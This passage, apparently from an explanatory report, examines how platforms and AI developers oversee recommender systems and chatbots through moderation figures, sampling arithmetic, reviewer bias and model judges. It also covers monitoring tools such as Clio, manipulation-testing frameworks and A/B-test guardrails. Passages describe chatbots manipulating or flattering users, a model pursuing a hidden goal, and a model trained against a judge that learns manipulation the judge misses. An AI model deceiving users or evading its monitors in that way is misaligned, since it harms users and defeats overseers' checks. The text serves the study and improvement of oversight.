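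The figures for advertising are less complete. Google's *Transparency Center* lists 8.3 billion "bad ads" blocked in 2025, or 23 million a day, but this excludes the ads Google allowed. More than 9 million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making advertisements, PPC Land reports. If each wrote new variants as often as advertisers using AdLlama did, about 20 in ten weeks, they would produce about 2.6 million variants a day.

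The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they employ. According to Social Media Today, TikTok had 3,738 for the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024. TikTok has 189 million users there, or about 50,000 per moderator. Social Media Today also found that Meta reported about 7,700 EU moderators in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report.

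Software makes most removals. The figures below come from IT-Online, Social Media Today and Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

| What the platform removed | Period | Removals | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok videos, worldwide | January to March 2026 | 184 million | 97% |
| TikTok uploads, EU | January to June 2026 | 104 million | 94% |
| Facebook posts, EU | January to June 2025 | 23.8 million | 81% |
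| Facebook and Instagram advertising and commerce content, EU | January to June 2025 | 10.7 million | 81% |

These shares are hard to verify. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with a public EU database of individual moderation decisions in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Eight platforms had entered 630 million decisions for that period. X labelled almost none of its decisions as automated but recorded making nearly all of them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram recorded no fully automated decisions, although their reports describe extensive automation. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but the database contains only 170,000.

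Moderators mostly enforce rules against things like nudity, fraud and spam. None of Meta's listed categories covers showing an acceptable film only to people it will frighten.

Suppose an advertising platform receives 10 million new variants a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each:

10,000,000 × 30 seconds = 300,000,000 seconds ≈ 83,000 hours

At six hours of reviewing a day, this takes about 14,000 reviewers, or more than 19,000 if they work five days a week. Meta could conceivably do it, since it says it has around 40,000 people working on safety and security, though not all of them review content. The same calculation gives about 560,000 reviewers for TikTok's 400 million daily uploads, and at least 3 million for Facebook and Instagram together.

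### Reading a sample

An overseer looking for a recurring fault doesn't have to read everything. If a fault affects a share p of items, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of meeting the fault at least once, this has to fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

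Suppose a feed treats 2 per cent of its users badly, the same share that the chatbot learned to mislead, and 1 per cent of what those users see is harmful. If they use the feed about as much as everyone else, p is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and the overseer needs to read about 15,000 items. That takes 125 hours, a day's work for 21 people. The number of items needed is the same whether the feed makes 10 million impressions a day or 10 billion.

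The sample has to come from impressions, because sampling from a list of variants would give a message that a million people saw the same weight as one that a single person saw. It also has to be random. Meta's software sends reviewers the posts that seem most severe, are spreading fastest or are most likely to break a rule. Such a queue is a sensible way to find posts to remove, but it can't show how common a fault is and will rarely contain faults that the software misses.

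An overseer who knows which users are at risk can limit the sample to what those users see. This raises p to 0.01, so 300 items and two and a half hours of reading are enough. As with the matched customer messages, the difficulty is guessing which group to look at.

Measuring how often a fault occurs takes much more reading than finding it. If the fault affects one item in 5,000, a sample of 15,000 contains three cases on average, too few to tell whether a new version has made things better or worse. Estimating the frequency to within about 20 per cent takes around 100 cases, which means reading 500,000 items over more than 4,000 hours. Even if a sample of 15,000 from 10 million items contains no faults, as many as 2,000 of the remaining items could be harmful. Reviewers therefore cannot approve every item at this volume, but they can still discover patterns.

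### What reviewers recognise

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers recognise every fault. If they catch only a share c of the faults, the sample has to grow to 3 / (c × p). With c at one half, the example needs 30,000 items and 250 hours. This correction works only if reviewers miss faults at random. If they all overlook the same kind of fault, c is zero for that kind, and reading more won't help. False alarms also add work, because somebody has to check the flagged items again. If reviewers wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless items, a sample of 15,000 will produce about 150 false alarms and, on average, at most three correct flags.

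Training affects what reviewers catch. Meta's estimate of how common nudity and sexual activity are on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent in late 2025. Meta attributes the rise to better reviewer training and workflow changes, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. If so, changes in labelling raised the measured rate by about half, even though nudity is one of the easier things to recognise.

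Most research on recognition asks whether people can tell AI-written text from human writing, and they usually can't. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments with 4,600 participants, in which people judging self-descriptions were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. In other research it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent. A systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes a study of 63 university lecturers who recognised 57 per cent of AI texts and 64 per cent of human ones. Familiarity seems to help more than brief training, as people who write with language models every day identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific cues in the text.

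Detecting AI-written text is a different task from detecting manipulation. An honest appeal for money is no worse if a model wrote it, and a human copywriter can falsely promise that every gift will be doubled. An overseer who needs to know where a text came from should check the system's records.

There is less evidence on manipulation itself. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem with the sycophantic GPT-4o after talking to it. The clinicians who approved the prompt that made Ash flatter people had read only the instructions, which may explain why they didn't notice a problem, though two cases are too few to establish this.

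A reviewer also needs the right material, and that depends on where the fault lies.

| Where the fault lies | Example | What the reviewer has to see |
|---|---|---|
| In the message | An invented offer to double every gift | The message and the charity's records |
| In the choice of recipient | A frightening film that only anxious people receive | The film and who received it |
| In the sequence | Forty videos about dieting in one evening | Everything the user saw that evening |
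| In a difference between users | Worse refund advice for customers short of money | Matching conversations with different customers |

Sampling single items cannot reveal a harmful sequence, however large the sample, because each item would pass review on its own. The overseer can instead sample users and review their whole feeds. If 2 per cent of users receive such a sequence, a sample of 3 / 0.02 = 150 users has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With 200 posts per feed and 30 seconds per post, the review again takes 250 hours. Reviewers also learn a lot about those 150 people, perhaps including their illnesses and politics, so the company needs their consent or a good way to conceal their identities.

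Sharma and colleagues found severe distortion of beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand of Claude's conversations. If the rate were exactly one in a thousand, an overseer would need to read 3,000 conversations in full to be 95 per cent sure of including a case. At ten minutes each, this would take 500 hours.

### Keeping up with the system

The 125 hours of reading in the feed example would take one reviewer 21 working days, and the company might have replaced the system by then. Slingshot AI tested each batch of prompts for Ash for about 48 hours. A company would need 11 reviewers to read 15,000 items in two working days. Meta tested its character chatbots for seven days, in which time three reviewers working every day could read the same number. Neither team would be large for a company with millions of users.

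A model that trains continuously, like the one behind X's feed, has no fixed version to review, so a sample collected over a week mixes results from different versions. Reviewers can find a persistent fault this way but may miss one that lasts only a couple of days.

Human reviewers often act on individual posts and advertisements after the audience has seen them. In the first half of 2025, Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on users' notices of illegal content, all of which Meta says it processed manually. A campaign the size of Save the Children's, which had 2.25 million impressions in two weeks, would get about 62,000 impressions in 9.2 hours. Some content stays up much longer before a platform acts. Trujillo and colleagues found that half of the items Pinterest acted on were more than a year old, though Pinterest may have found some of them through new checks on old posts.

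Live conversation allows no time for review. A typical reply from the AI that beat the elite debaters takes a person more than a minute to read, so having a reviewer approve each one would make the chatbot too slow for most uses.

The company decides how much time reviewers get. It can hold back a new model until people have read a sample of its conversations, or hold an advertisement until somebody has approved it. Waiting costs money, but it removes much of the problem. It won't reveal harm that takes months to develop, because that harm won't appear in an early sample.

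### How people behave as overseers

Reviewers who have the right material and enough time may still defer to the software. Psychologists call this automation bias, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises several experiments on it. In aviation research by Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999), people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) gave people a pretrial case file with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity because participants anchored on the number.

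In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that human oversight doesn't protect against the harms of algorithms, and that requiring it can make matters worse. The promise of a human check gives governments a false sense of security, so agencies can adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms do.

Green writes about government, but advertisers who select generated texts are in a similar position. They approve what the software suggests, and their approval makes them responsible for it, whether or not they can judge its effects. His argument applies less to an overseer who reads a random sample without seeing a recommendation. It applies again if the screen shows the software's recommendation beside each item, so a platform should hide the recommendation until the reviewer has decided.

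Newer research doesn't suggest that better AI removes the problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgements with access to an AI they know is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It concludes that it is difficult to give these people meaningful help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an "irony of automation", in which people find it harder to intervene reliably as a system becomes more capable. Automation leaves them least prepared for the rare events in which they are most needed.

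In the feed example, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each item reads 720 items in a six-hour day. If one item in 5,000 has a fault, the reviewer comes across a faulty item about every seven working days. Few people can still read carefully after a week of harmless items.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also says to prevent fatigue and overload, and it recommends measuring how well oversight works instead of assuming it works. A company could mix known faults into the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. This would give a value for c in the sampling formula, and reviewers might stay more alert if they regularly had something to find.

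*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that poor working conditions can also reduce overseers' motivation and attention. Content moderators sometimes have to look at graphic material. Meta says its contracts with moderation companies require psychological support, including individual and group sessions and a round-the-clock service, but figures on sick leave and resignations would be better evidence of how reviewers are coping. As software takes over the obvious removals, difficult cases probably make up more of what the remaining reviewers see.

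### What human review is good for

Meta still leaves many judgements about context to people. In the EU, software made 99 per cent of Facebook's removals for spam, but only 15 per cent for bullying and harassment and 11 per cent for violence and incitement. An insult can be a joke between friends or an attack by a stranger, and a reviewer who can see the exchange is more likely to know which.

People also correct mistakes when users complain. Since the DSA came into force, users have appealed against 165 million moderation decisions and platforms have reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can take a dispute to an independent settlement body instead of a court. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and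 TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of closed cases.

People appeal mainly when they think the platform was wrong, so these percentages are not error rates for moderation as a whole. On Facebook and Instagram, 4.1 per cent of automated actions were later reversed. For automated actions on Facebook posts, the figure ranged from 5.9 per cent in Slovenian to 24.7 per cent in Maltese, so an average can hide poor performance in some languages. The public figures also don't show whether a person decided every appeal. Meta's median time for deciding a complaint was 0.9 hours, short enough that software may have handled some.

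Appeals are much better at correcting wrongful removals than harmful targeting, because people appeal only when they know there is something to complain about. An author finds out when a post disappears, but the anxious viewer of the charity's film doesn't know why she saw it.

Legitimacy is a further reason to keep people involved. Someone who loses an account can reasonably want a person to listen, explain the decision and take responsibility for it, even if software would make fewer mistakes. Individual cases can also lead to rule changes. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on disputed moderation decisions, also makes recommendations to the company. By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, and for 80 per cent of them it had committed to implementing the recommendation or exploring whether it could.

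Moderation software also needs human judgements for training and testing. Before launching a new moderation tool, Meta runs it without letting it act, and reviewers assess what it would have done. After launch, the company audits random samples of decisions by software and people.

Such samples should include items the software passed, because otherwise nobody can tell how much it misses. Trujillo and colleagues show that Facebook reported an accuracy of 100 per cent for its automated moderation in the second half of 2025, but a recall (the share of rule-breaking items caught) of only 52 per cent. Both figures can be right, after rounding, because most posts break no rules. If 1,000 posts in a million break the rules, and the software catches 520 of them and wrongly flags 20 others, it classifies 99.95 per cent of all posts correctly while missing nearly half of those that break the rules.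 YouTube reported a recall of 0.15 per cent for user content, which is so low that a reporting error seems likely.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to help measure how common rule-breaking content is. If similar models both remove posts and label the sample used to estimate how much rule-breaking content remains, they may miss the same violations, and the estimate will then be too low. An overseer can check for this by asking for people to label a random part of the sample without seeing the AI's labels.

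## Using automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is software that checks whether an advertisement, post or conversation fits a written definition. Some automated reviewers are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and give each item a score between 0 and 1. Others, known as model judges, are general language models that follow written instructions. A classifier is cheap enough to run on every item but usually needs thousands of labelled examples. A judge costs more per item, but a company can change what it looks for by editing the instructions.

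### Building a reviewer and checking it

The company first needs a definition that would lead two people to label the same items in the same way. "Is this message manipulative?" is too vague. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead asked a judge about eight specific cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency.

Human reviewers label a sample without seeing the software's verdicts. A random sample contains few examples of a rare fault, so teams add likely cases from elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues assembled 499 replies from 271 conversations, some with people and some with simulated users. They collected 5,401 labels from crowd workers, as well as labels from experts. If an earlier version of the software picks the extra cases, the sample will leave out whatever that version misses. The first sign may be users' complaints about something no label covers.

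The company then compares the software's verdicts with labels it did not use to build the software. It needs to measure the share of faulty items the software misses and the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, both overall and for each language and kind of user.

Once the software is running, the company can block items with high scores, pass those with low scores and send the uncertain ones to people. If people find almost all of the uncertain items harmful, or almost none, the score cutoffs are in the wrong place.

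Advertisers, users and chatbots all change, so people have to label a new random sample periodically, including items the software passed. If the software flags fewer items while complaints stay level, it has probably stopped detecting some forms of the fault.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a platform receives 10 million items a day, of which 0.1 per cent, or 10,000, are manipulative. Its software catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest:

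correct flags = 0.90 × 10,000 = 9,000

wrong flags = 0.01 × 9,990,000 = 99,900

Only 9,000 of the 108,900 flags, or 8 per cent, are correct. Harmless items are so common that even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the manipulative items do. At 30 seconds each, checking the flags takes about 900 hours a day, or 151 people reviewing for six hours each. This is still far less than the 83,000 hours needed to read all 10 million items.

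The platform can reduce the work by requiring a higher score before it flags an item. The second row of this table repeats the example. The other rows assume that the scores of manipulative and harmless items each follow a normal distribution.

| Manipulative items caught | Harmless items flagged | Flags a day | Flags that are correct | Cases missed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
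| 98% | 5% | 509,000 | 2% | 200 | 4,240 |
| 90% | 1% | 109,000 | 8% | 1,000 | 910 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 17,000 | 41% | 3,000 | 140 |
| 46% | 0.01% | 5,600 | 82% | 5,400 | 47 |

Moving from the second row to the third cuts the checking by 84 per cent and triples the number of missed cases. A platform could also vary the threshold, accepting more false alarms for advertisements about to reach a million people than for those that will reach a hundred.

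Missed cases take a long time to find. In the second row, about one in 9,900 of the items the software passes is manipulative. By the sampling formula used for human reviewers, people would have to read about 30,000 passed items, which would take about 250 hours, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

An automated reviewer's flags can be correct much more often in tests than in use, because test sets contain so many faulty items. On clear examples, the judge used by Akbulut and colleagues was right 94.8 per cent of the time. It caught 93.8 per cent of the cues, and 92.8 per cent of its flags were correct. These figures imply that roughly 39 per cent of the test items contained a cue and that the judge wrongly flagged about 4.6 per cent of the others. If the error rates stayed the same but only one item in a thousand had the fault, about 2 per cent of flags would be correct. An overseer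 who hears that 93 per cent of flags are correct should ask how common the fault was in the test.

### Agreement between model judges and people

Several evaluations compare automated judges with human raters. *Lies We Can See* (2026) covers 23 specific deceptive behaviours by AI players in a game. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) covers how chatbots respond when a user disagrees, and its hardest label records what happened to the chatbot's original claim. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), raters scored manipulation in conversations with chatbots that had a hidden goal. *CogManip* (2026) contains manipulation scores for 1,680 dialogues.

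Two of these report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each flag a random 10 per cent of items will agree on 82 per cent of all items, mostly because both leave an item unflagged. If they instead agree on 91 per cent, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure.

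| Evaluation | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *Lies We Can See* | Kappa 0.79 | Kappa 0.71 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, hardest label | Kappa 0.54 | Kappa 0.52 |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Alpha 0.61 | Correlation 0.57 |
| *CogManip* | Raters used the scale very differently | Correlation 0.46 |

Agreement was highest where raters looked for specific behaviours, though the rows don't form a strict ranking because the measures and tasks differ. A correlation of 0.46 means the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's scores. *CogManip* treats its very small p-value as strong evidence that the judge is consistent with people, but with 1,680 dialogues even a weak relationship would produce one.

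An automated judge can also make different mistakes from human reviewers even when their kappas are similar. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge agreed with a person on the hardest label about as well as two people agreed with each other. But when both people had chosen the same one of four options, the judge chose it only 44.9 per cent of the time. This rose to 85.2 per cent when the options were reduced to whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim.

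People also find manipulation hard to grade. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, two trained raters gave the same score from 1 to 5 in only six of 17 conversations. The judge still gave the chatbot a higher average score for how far it pursued a hidden goal when it had manipulative instructions (2.17) than when it did not (1.17). A judge of this quality is more useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot over many conversations than for deciding whether one conversation was manipulative.

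Akbulut and colleagues also tested their judge on hard cases, where its accuracy fell from 94.8 to 57.3 per cent. On a small number of these, experts agreed more with the judge (alpha 0.15) than with laypeople (alpha −0.05). The researchers take this as a sign that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than laypeople do. But an alpha of 0.15 is barely better than chance, so nobody's labels, including the experts', are a reliable standard on hard cases.

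### Monitoring real conversations

Companies can also use models to study conversations that no employee reads. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for this, in which AI models analyse conversations and give staff summaries of the patterns. Sharma and colleagues used it to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35 per cent of the total. A larger model then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Finally, software grouped descriptions of similar conversations, and a model summarised each group.

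The larger model flagged a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of all conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds studied appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Beliefs were most often at risk because the chatbot eagerly confirmed what the user already thought. It rarely invented facts, so a reviewer that looks only for fabrication would miss most of these cases.

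Sharma and colleagues checked the larger model against one person's ratings of 50 conversations, each on seven scales. The two gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and were within one level 96 per cent of the time. This agreement is good enough to compare topics, but measuring a rate as low as 0.076 per cent requires a much more accurate reviewer. If the model wrongly rated just 1 per cent of the 110,233 conversations as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, almost as many as the roughly 1,140 it found. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out an error rate of 1 per cent. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

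Reading the group summaries showed that a scale meant to find users who submit to the chatbot's authority had also wrongly picked up users who ordered the chatbot to call them "Master".

### How laboratories test for harmful manipulation

Google also tests for manipulation before it releases a model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for models that could cause severe harm. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, says a model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm. Google calls this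 level exploratory and does not define it numerically.

Akbulut and colleagues describe the method behind Google's manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro. In their experiments, a control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model. Participants then made small decisions they believed were real, such as whether to donate or invest a bonus. Compared with the cards, the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In health, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a reassuring result for one topic or country doesn't show that a model is safe in others.

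Counting cues is also a poor predictor of how much people's beliefs change. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change, while disparaging outsiders and casting doubt on the person's surroundings correlated with more. These correlations may not be causal, because the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting.

Google sets an alert threshold to warn that a model may soon reach the critical level. A model that crosses the alert threshold gets a closer assessment, though Google may also move the threshold if it considers the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. Once a model reaches the critical level, Google needs a safety case (a written argument supported by evidence) and internal approval before releasing it publicly. Google may consider whether competitors' public models have the same ability with weaker safeguards.

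The framework leaves out a good deal of manipulation. Version 3.1 added lower levels for significant but not severe harm from chemical, biological and similar weapons, AI research and misaligned models, but not from manipulation. A shop chatbot that steers cash-strapped customers towards worse refunds would probably fall below the only level for manipulation. The experiments can't settle the question of severe harm, because researchers can't ethically cause it.

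In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk. It removed the category in April 2025 and said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. These measures can address a wider range of cases than a threshold for severe harm, but they don't set a level of persuasive ability that would delay a release.

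### Training against the reviewer

A developer with a working reviewer may also want to use it in training. General rewards don't necessarily remove the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies on 360 prompts designed to draw out the behaviour they were studying. Choosing the reply that the model scored highest, from up to 32, did not change the rate of that behaviour much. Wei and colleagues got better results in the Old Bailey experiment by penalising each dishonest strategy that a judge found.

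A model penalised for replies that a judge flags as manipulative can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by manipulating in ways the judge doesn't recognise. Suppose a chatbot sends 100 manipulative replies in every 10,000, and the judge flags 90 of them. After training with the penalty, it sends 40, of which the judge flags 10. Manipulation has fallen by 60 per cent, but flags have fallen by 89 per cent because the judge now catches only a quarter of the manipulative replies instead of nine-tenths.

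Choosing between versions has the same effect, though a milder one. If a team tests 50 versions and releases the one with the fewest flags, it will favour versions whose faults the judge misses.

### Reviewers that miss the same things

A second reviewer is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first one's. If two reviewers each miss 1,000 of 10,000 manipulative items and their mistakes are unrelated, about 100 items will get past both, compared with all 1,000 if they miss the same items.

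Models trained on similar text by similar methods may well share mistakes. In the Anthropic study, one Claude model rated conversations held by other Claude models. If all of them treat a certain kind of warm reassurance as polite, the chatbots will use it freely and the reviewer won't flag it. The checks might not reveal this shared mistake. The study found that the small screening model dropped about 12 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, but those conversations were identified using the larger Claude model's ratings. Similarly, Akbulut and colleagues drew their hard cases from replies that an earlier version of their judge had flagged, so those cases couldn't reveal cues that version had missed.

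A developer can guard against both problems by using one reviewer in training and keeping another only for measurement. The second should be as different from the first as possible, for example by coming from another company or by checking claims against a database instead of reading for tone. If the first reviewer starts to flag less content and the second does not, the model has probably learnt to avoid the first reviewer's flags. Sending private conversations to another company's model reduces users' privacy, so it may be better to run a model with downloadable weights on the developer's own computers.

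People also need to label a fresh random sample after each round of training, because old labels describe the old model's methods. The developer should also keep the new labels out of training. An overseer can ask when people last labelled a sample, how many items they read and whether the developer has ever used the measuring judge to train or select the model.

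## Overseeing the objective and the outcomes

Besides reviewing what a system has produced, people can control what they tell it to maximise and measure how it affects its users. This takes fewer decisions than reading content, but still a great many. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run over 100,000. Booking.com runs 25,000 a year, or about 100 every working day.

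A company can divide the work into six steps. A guardrail is a metric that a change must not make worse, and a rollback is a return to the previous version.

| Step | Who should decide | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the target metric, its weights and the goal behind it | The team that builds the system writes the record and an overseer checks it | Staff time | The record goes out of date, or software chooses the weights |
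| Approve changes | Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the target metric | Slower launches | Approvers face too many changes and wave them through |
| Set guardrails | Staff responsible for users' welfare, before the test | Larger tests and fewer profitable launches | Managers grant exceptions, or small harms add up |
| Keep a holdout | Senior management, because each team wants to launch to everyone | Two versions to maintain, and some users miss improvements | The company starts it late or ends it early |
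| Split results by group | People who know the groups, such as clinicians | Sensitive data and larger samples | Nobody thinks of the group that suffers |
| Fix rollback triggers | The overseer and the engineers, before launch | Occasional false alarms | Managers reinterpret the trigger afterwards |

### Recording the objective and approving changes

A useful record lists each rewarded behaviour with its weight and the period over which the system counts it. It also gives the date and reason for every change, because weights can change often. X altered its weight for "not interested" four times in about three months. If software learns the weights, as at Kuaishou, the company can record both the reward and the weights the software picks.

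*AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents at Kuaishou that propose changes to the ranking, write the code and run the A/B tests. In three weeks they turned 374 ideas into ten changes ready to launch, which raised the time people spent in the app by 0.561 per cent. When an idea needs human review, a person approves, revises, defers or rejects it before the agents write any code. Nobody knows the effect on users at that point, so a second person should review the test results before launch.

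No one can study 100 changes a day, but an approver could read every change to the target metric, the weights, the reward period or the use of personal data, and check a random sample of the rest.

### Guardrails

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) sets out the rule Spotify uses. A change succeeds only if at least one success metric has significantly improved, no metric has significantly worsened, and every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test, which must rule out any harm larger than a margin set in advance.

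Suppose the managers of a video app will accept a rise of at most 1 per cent in late-night use. A test of a proposed change estimates a rise of 0.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from −0.3 to 1.1. The rise isn't statistically significant, so a manager who checks only for significant harm will launch the change. But the change fails the non-inferiority test, because the range includes rises above 1 per cent. The choice between these two checks matters most in small tests, which seldom detect significant harm even when it exists.

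Guardrails require larger tests. If a harmless change has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten unrelated guardrails, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent. To raise the chance of passing all ten to about 80 per cent, the company needs a 98 per cent chance on each guardrail, which requires roughly twice as many users in the test.

Complaints arrive quickly, but only from people who notice a problem. Measuring regret requires a follow-up survey. Platforms can measure late-night use from records they already keep, though they may not treat it as a warning. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. The investigation was still open when the Commission published this preliminary finding.

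Small harms can pass every test and still add up. If 100 successive changes each raise late-night use by 0.1 per cent, each stays within a 1 per cent margin, but together they raise it by 10.5 per cent. Exceptions also weaken guardrails. Kuaishou's system blocks changes that severely worsen a guardrail metric, but a change that worsens one moderately can go ahead after an exception review if the gain is large enough. An overseer should ask how often these reviews end in a launch.

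### Holdouts and effects that reverse

A holdout group that receives none of the 100 changes would reveal their combined effect, and it can also reveal effects that reverse over time. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, and Sigerson and colleagues found that this is usually long enough to get the direction right. In 95 per cent of 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

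The exceptions often involve content quality. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer penalties for low-quality material such as clickbait. After a month these users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts and advertisements than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but up after three months.

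*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) explains one way this can happen. Suppose an app has 1,000 loyal users, of whom 95 per cent stay each month, and 1,000 casual users, of whom half stay. Every month 50 loyal and 500 casual users join, so the totals are steady. A change then lowers loyal users' retention to 94 per cent and raises casual users' to 53 per cent. In the first month the app keeps 1,470 people instead of 1,450, and the A/B test looks good. But eventually the loyal group shrinks to 50 / 0.06 = 833 while the casual group grows only to 500 / 0.47 = 1,064, leaving the app with 5 per cent fewer users.

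Sigerson and colleagues warn that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce, partly because companies run long experiments mainly on their most important changes. Nearly all of the paper's examples also concern activity or revenue. A platform could run a two-year holdout and learn nothing about users' wellbeing if it never asked them about it.

### How many people a test needs

To compare the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is:

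n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

In this formula, d is the effect in standard deviations, and 1.96 and 0.84 have the same meaning as in the formula for click-through rates. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. A small holdout compared with millions of other users needs half as many people as each of two equal groups would, because the larger group's average is almost exact.

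| Effect (SD) | People in each of two equal groups | People in a holdout compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1,100 | 540 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 8,700 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 78,000 |

The experiment on X found a shift in opinion of 0.12 SD, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a change in polarisation of about 0.03 SD. A platform with 10 million users can put 1 per cent of them in a holdout and detect an effect of 0.01 SD on anything it records automatically. But if only one in ten people in the holdout answers a survey, the platform gets 10,000 responses, just enough to detect an effect of 0.03 SD.

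Outside researchers would need about 35,000 participants to detect an effect of 0.03 SD. At an assumed $50 each, that would cost $1.7 million, and more if people drop out. Researchers can reduce the number by also measuring everyone beforehand. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, they need about half as many people.

### Vulnerable groups and rollback

Suppose a change harms 2 per cent of users by 0.5 SD and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.01 SD, which takes 157,000 people per group to detect. Among the affected users alone, 63 per group are enough. A random sample of about 3,200 users per group would include that many, so analysing the affected users separately reduces the required sample about fiftyfold, provided the company knows whom to look for.

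A company may not know which of its users are lonely or in debt. Its records show age and late-night use but usually not these traits, and collecting that information creates a privacy risk. Testing for effects in many groups also produces false alarms. If a company tests 20 groups and there are no real effects, on average one will look significant at the 5 per cent level. The company should name the groups in advance and check any unexpected result on new users.

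A rollback trigger needs a metric, a threshold and a person with the authority to act on it. If staff check a standard significance test ten times as data arrive and stop at the first significant result, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 19 per cent, so repeated checks need a stricter threshold.

A company can reverse an update quickly, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A rollback restores the earlier software, but it does not undo any decisions people made on the chatbot's advice. Similarly, users of X kept following accounts that its ranking had shown them.

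### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

These steps help only if somebody acts on the results. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), especially between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes what followed, based on internal documents. A like earned a post 1 point, a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or message 30, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' wellbeing, but the documents show that Facebook was also worried that people were commenting and posting less.

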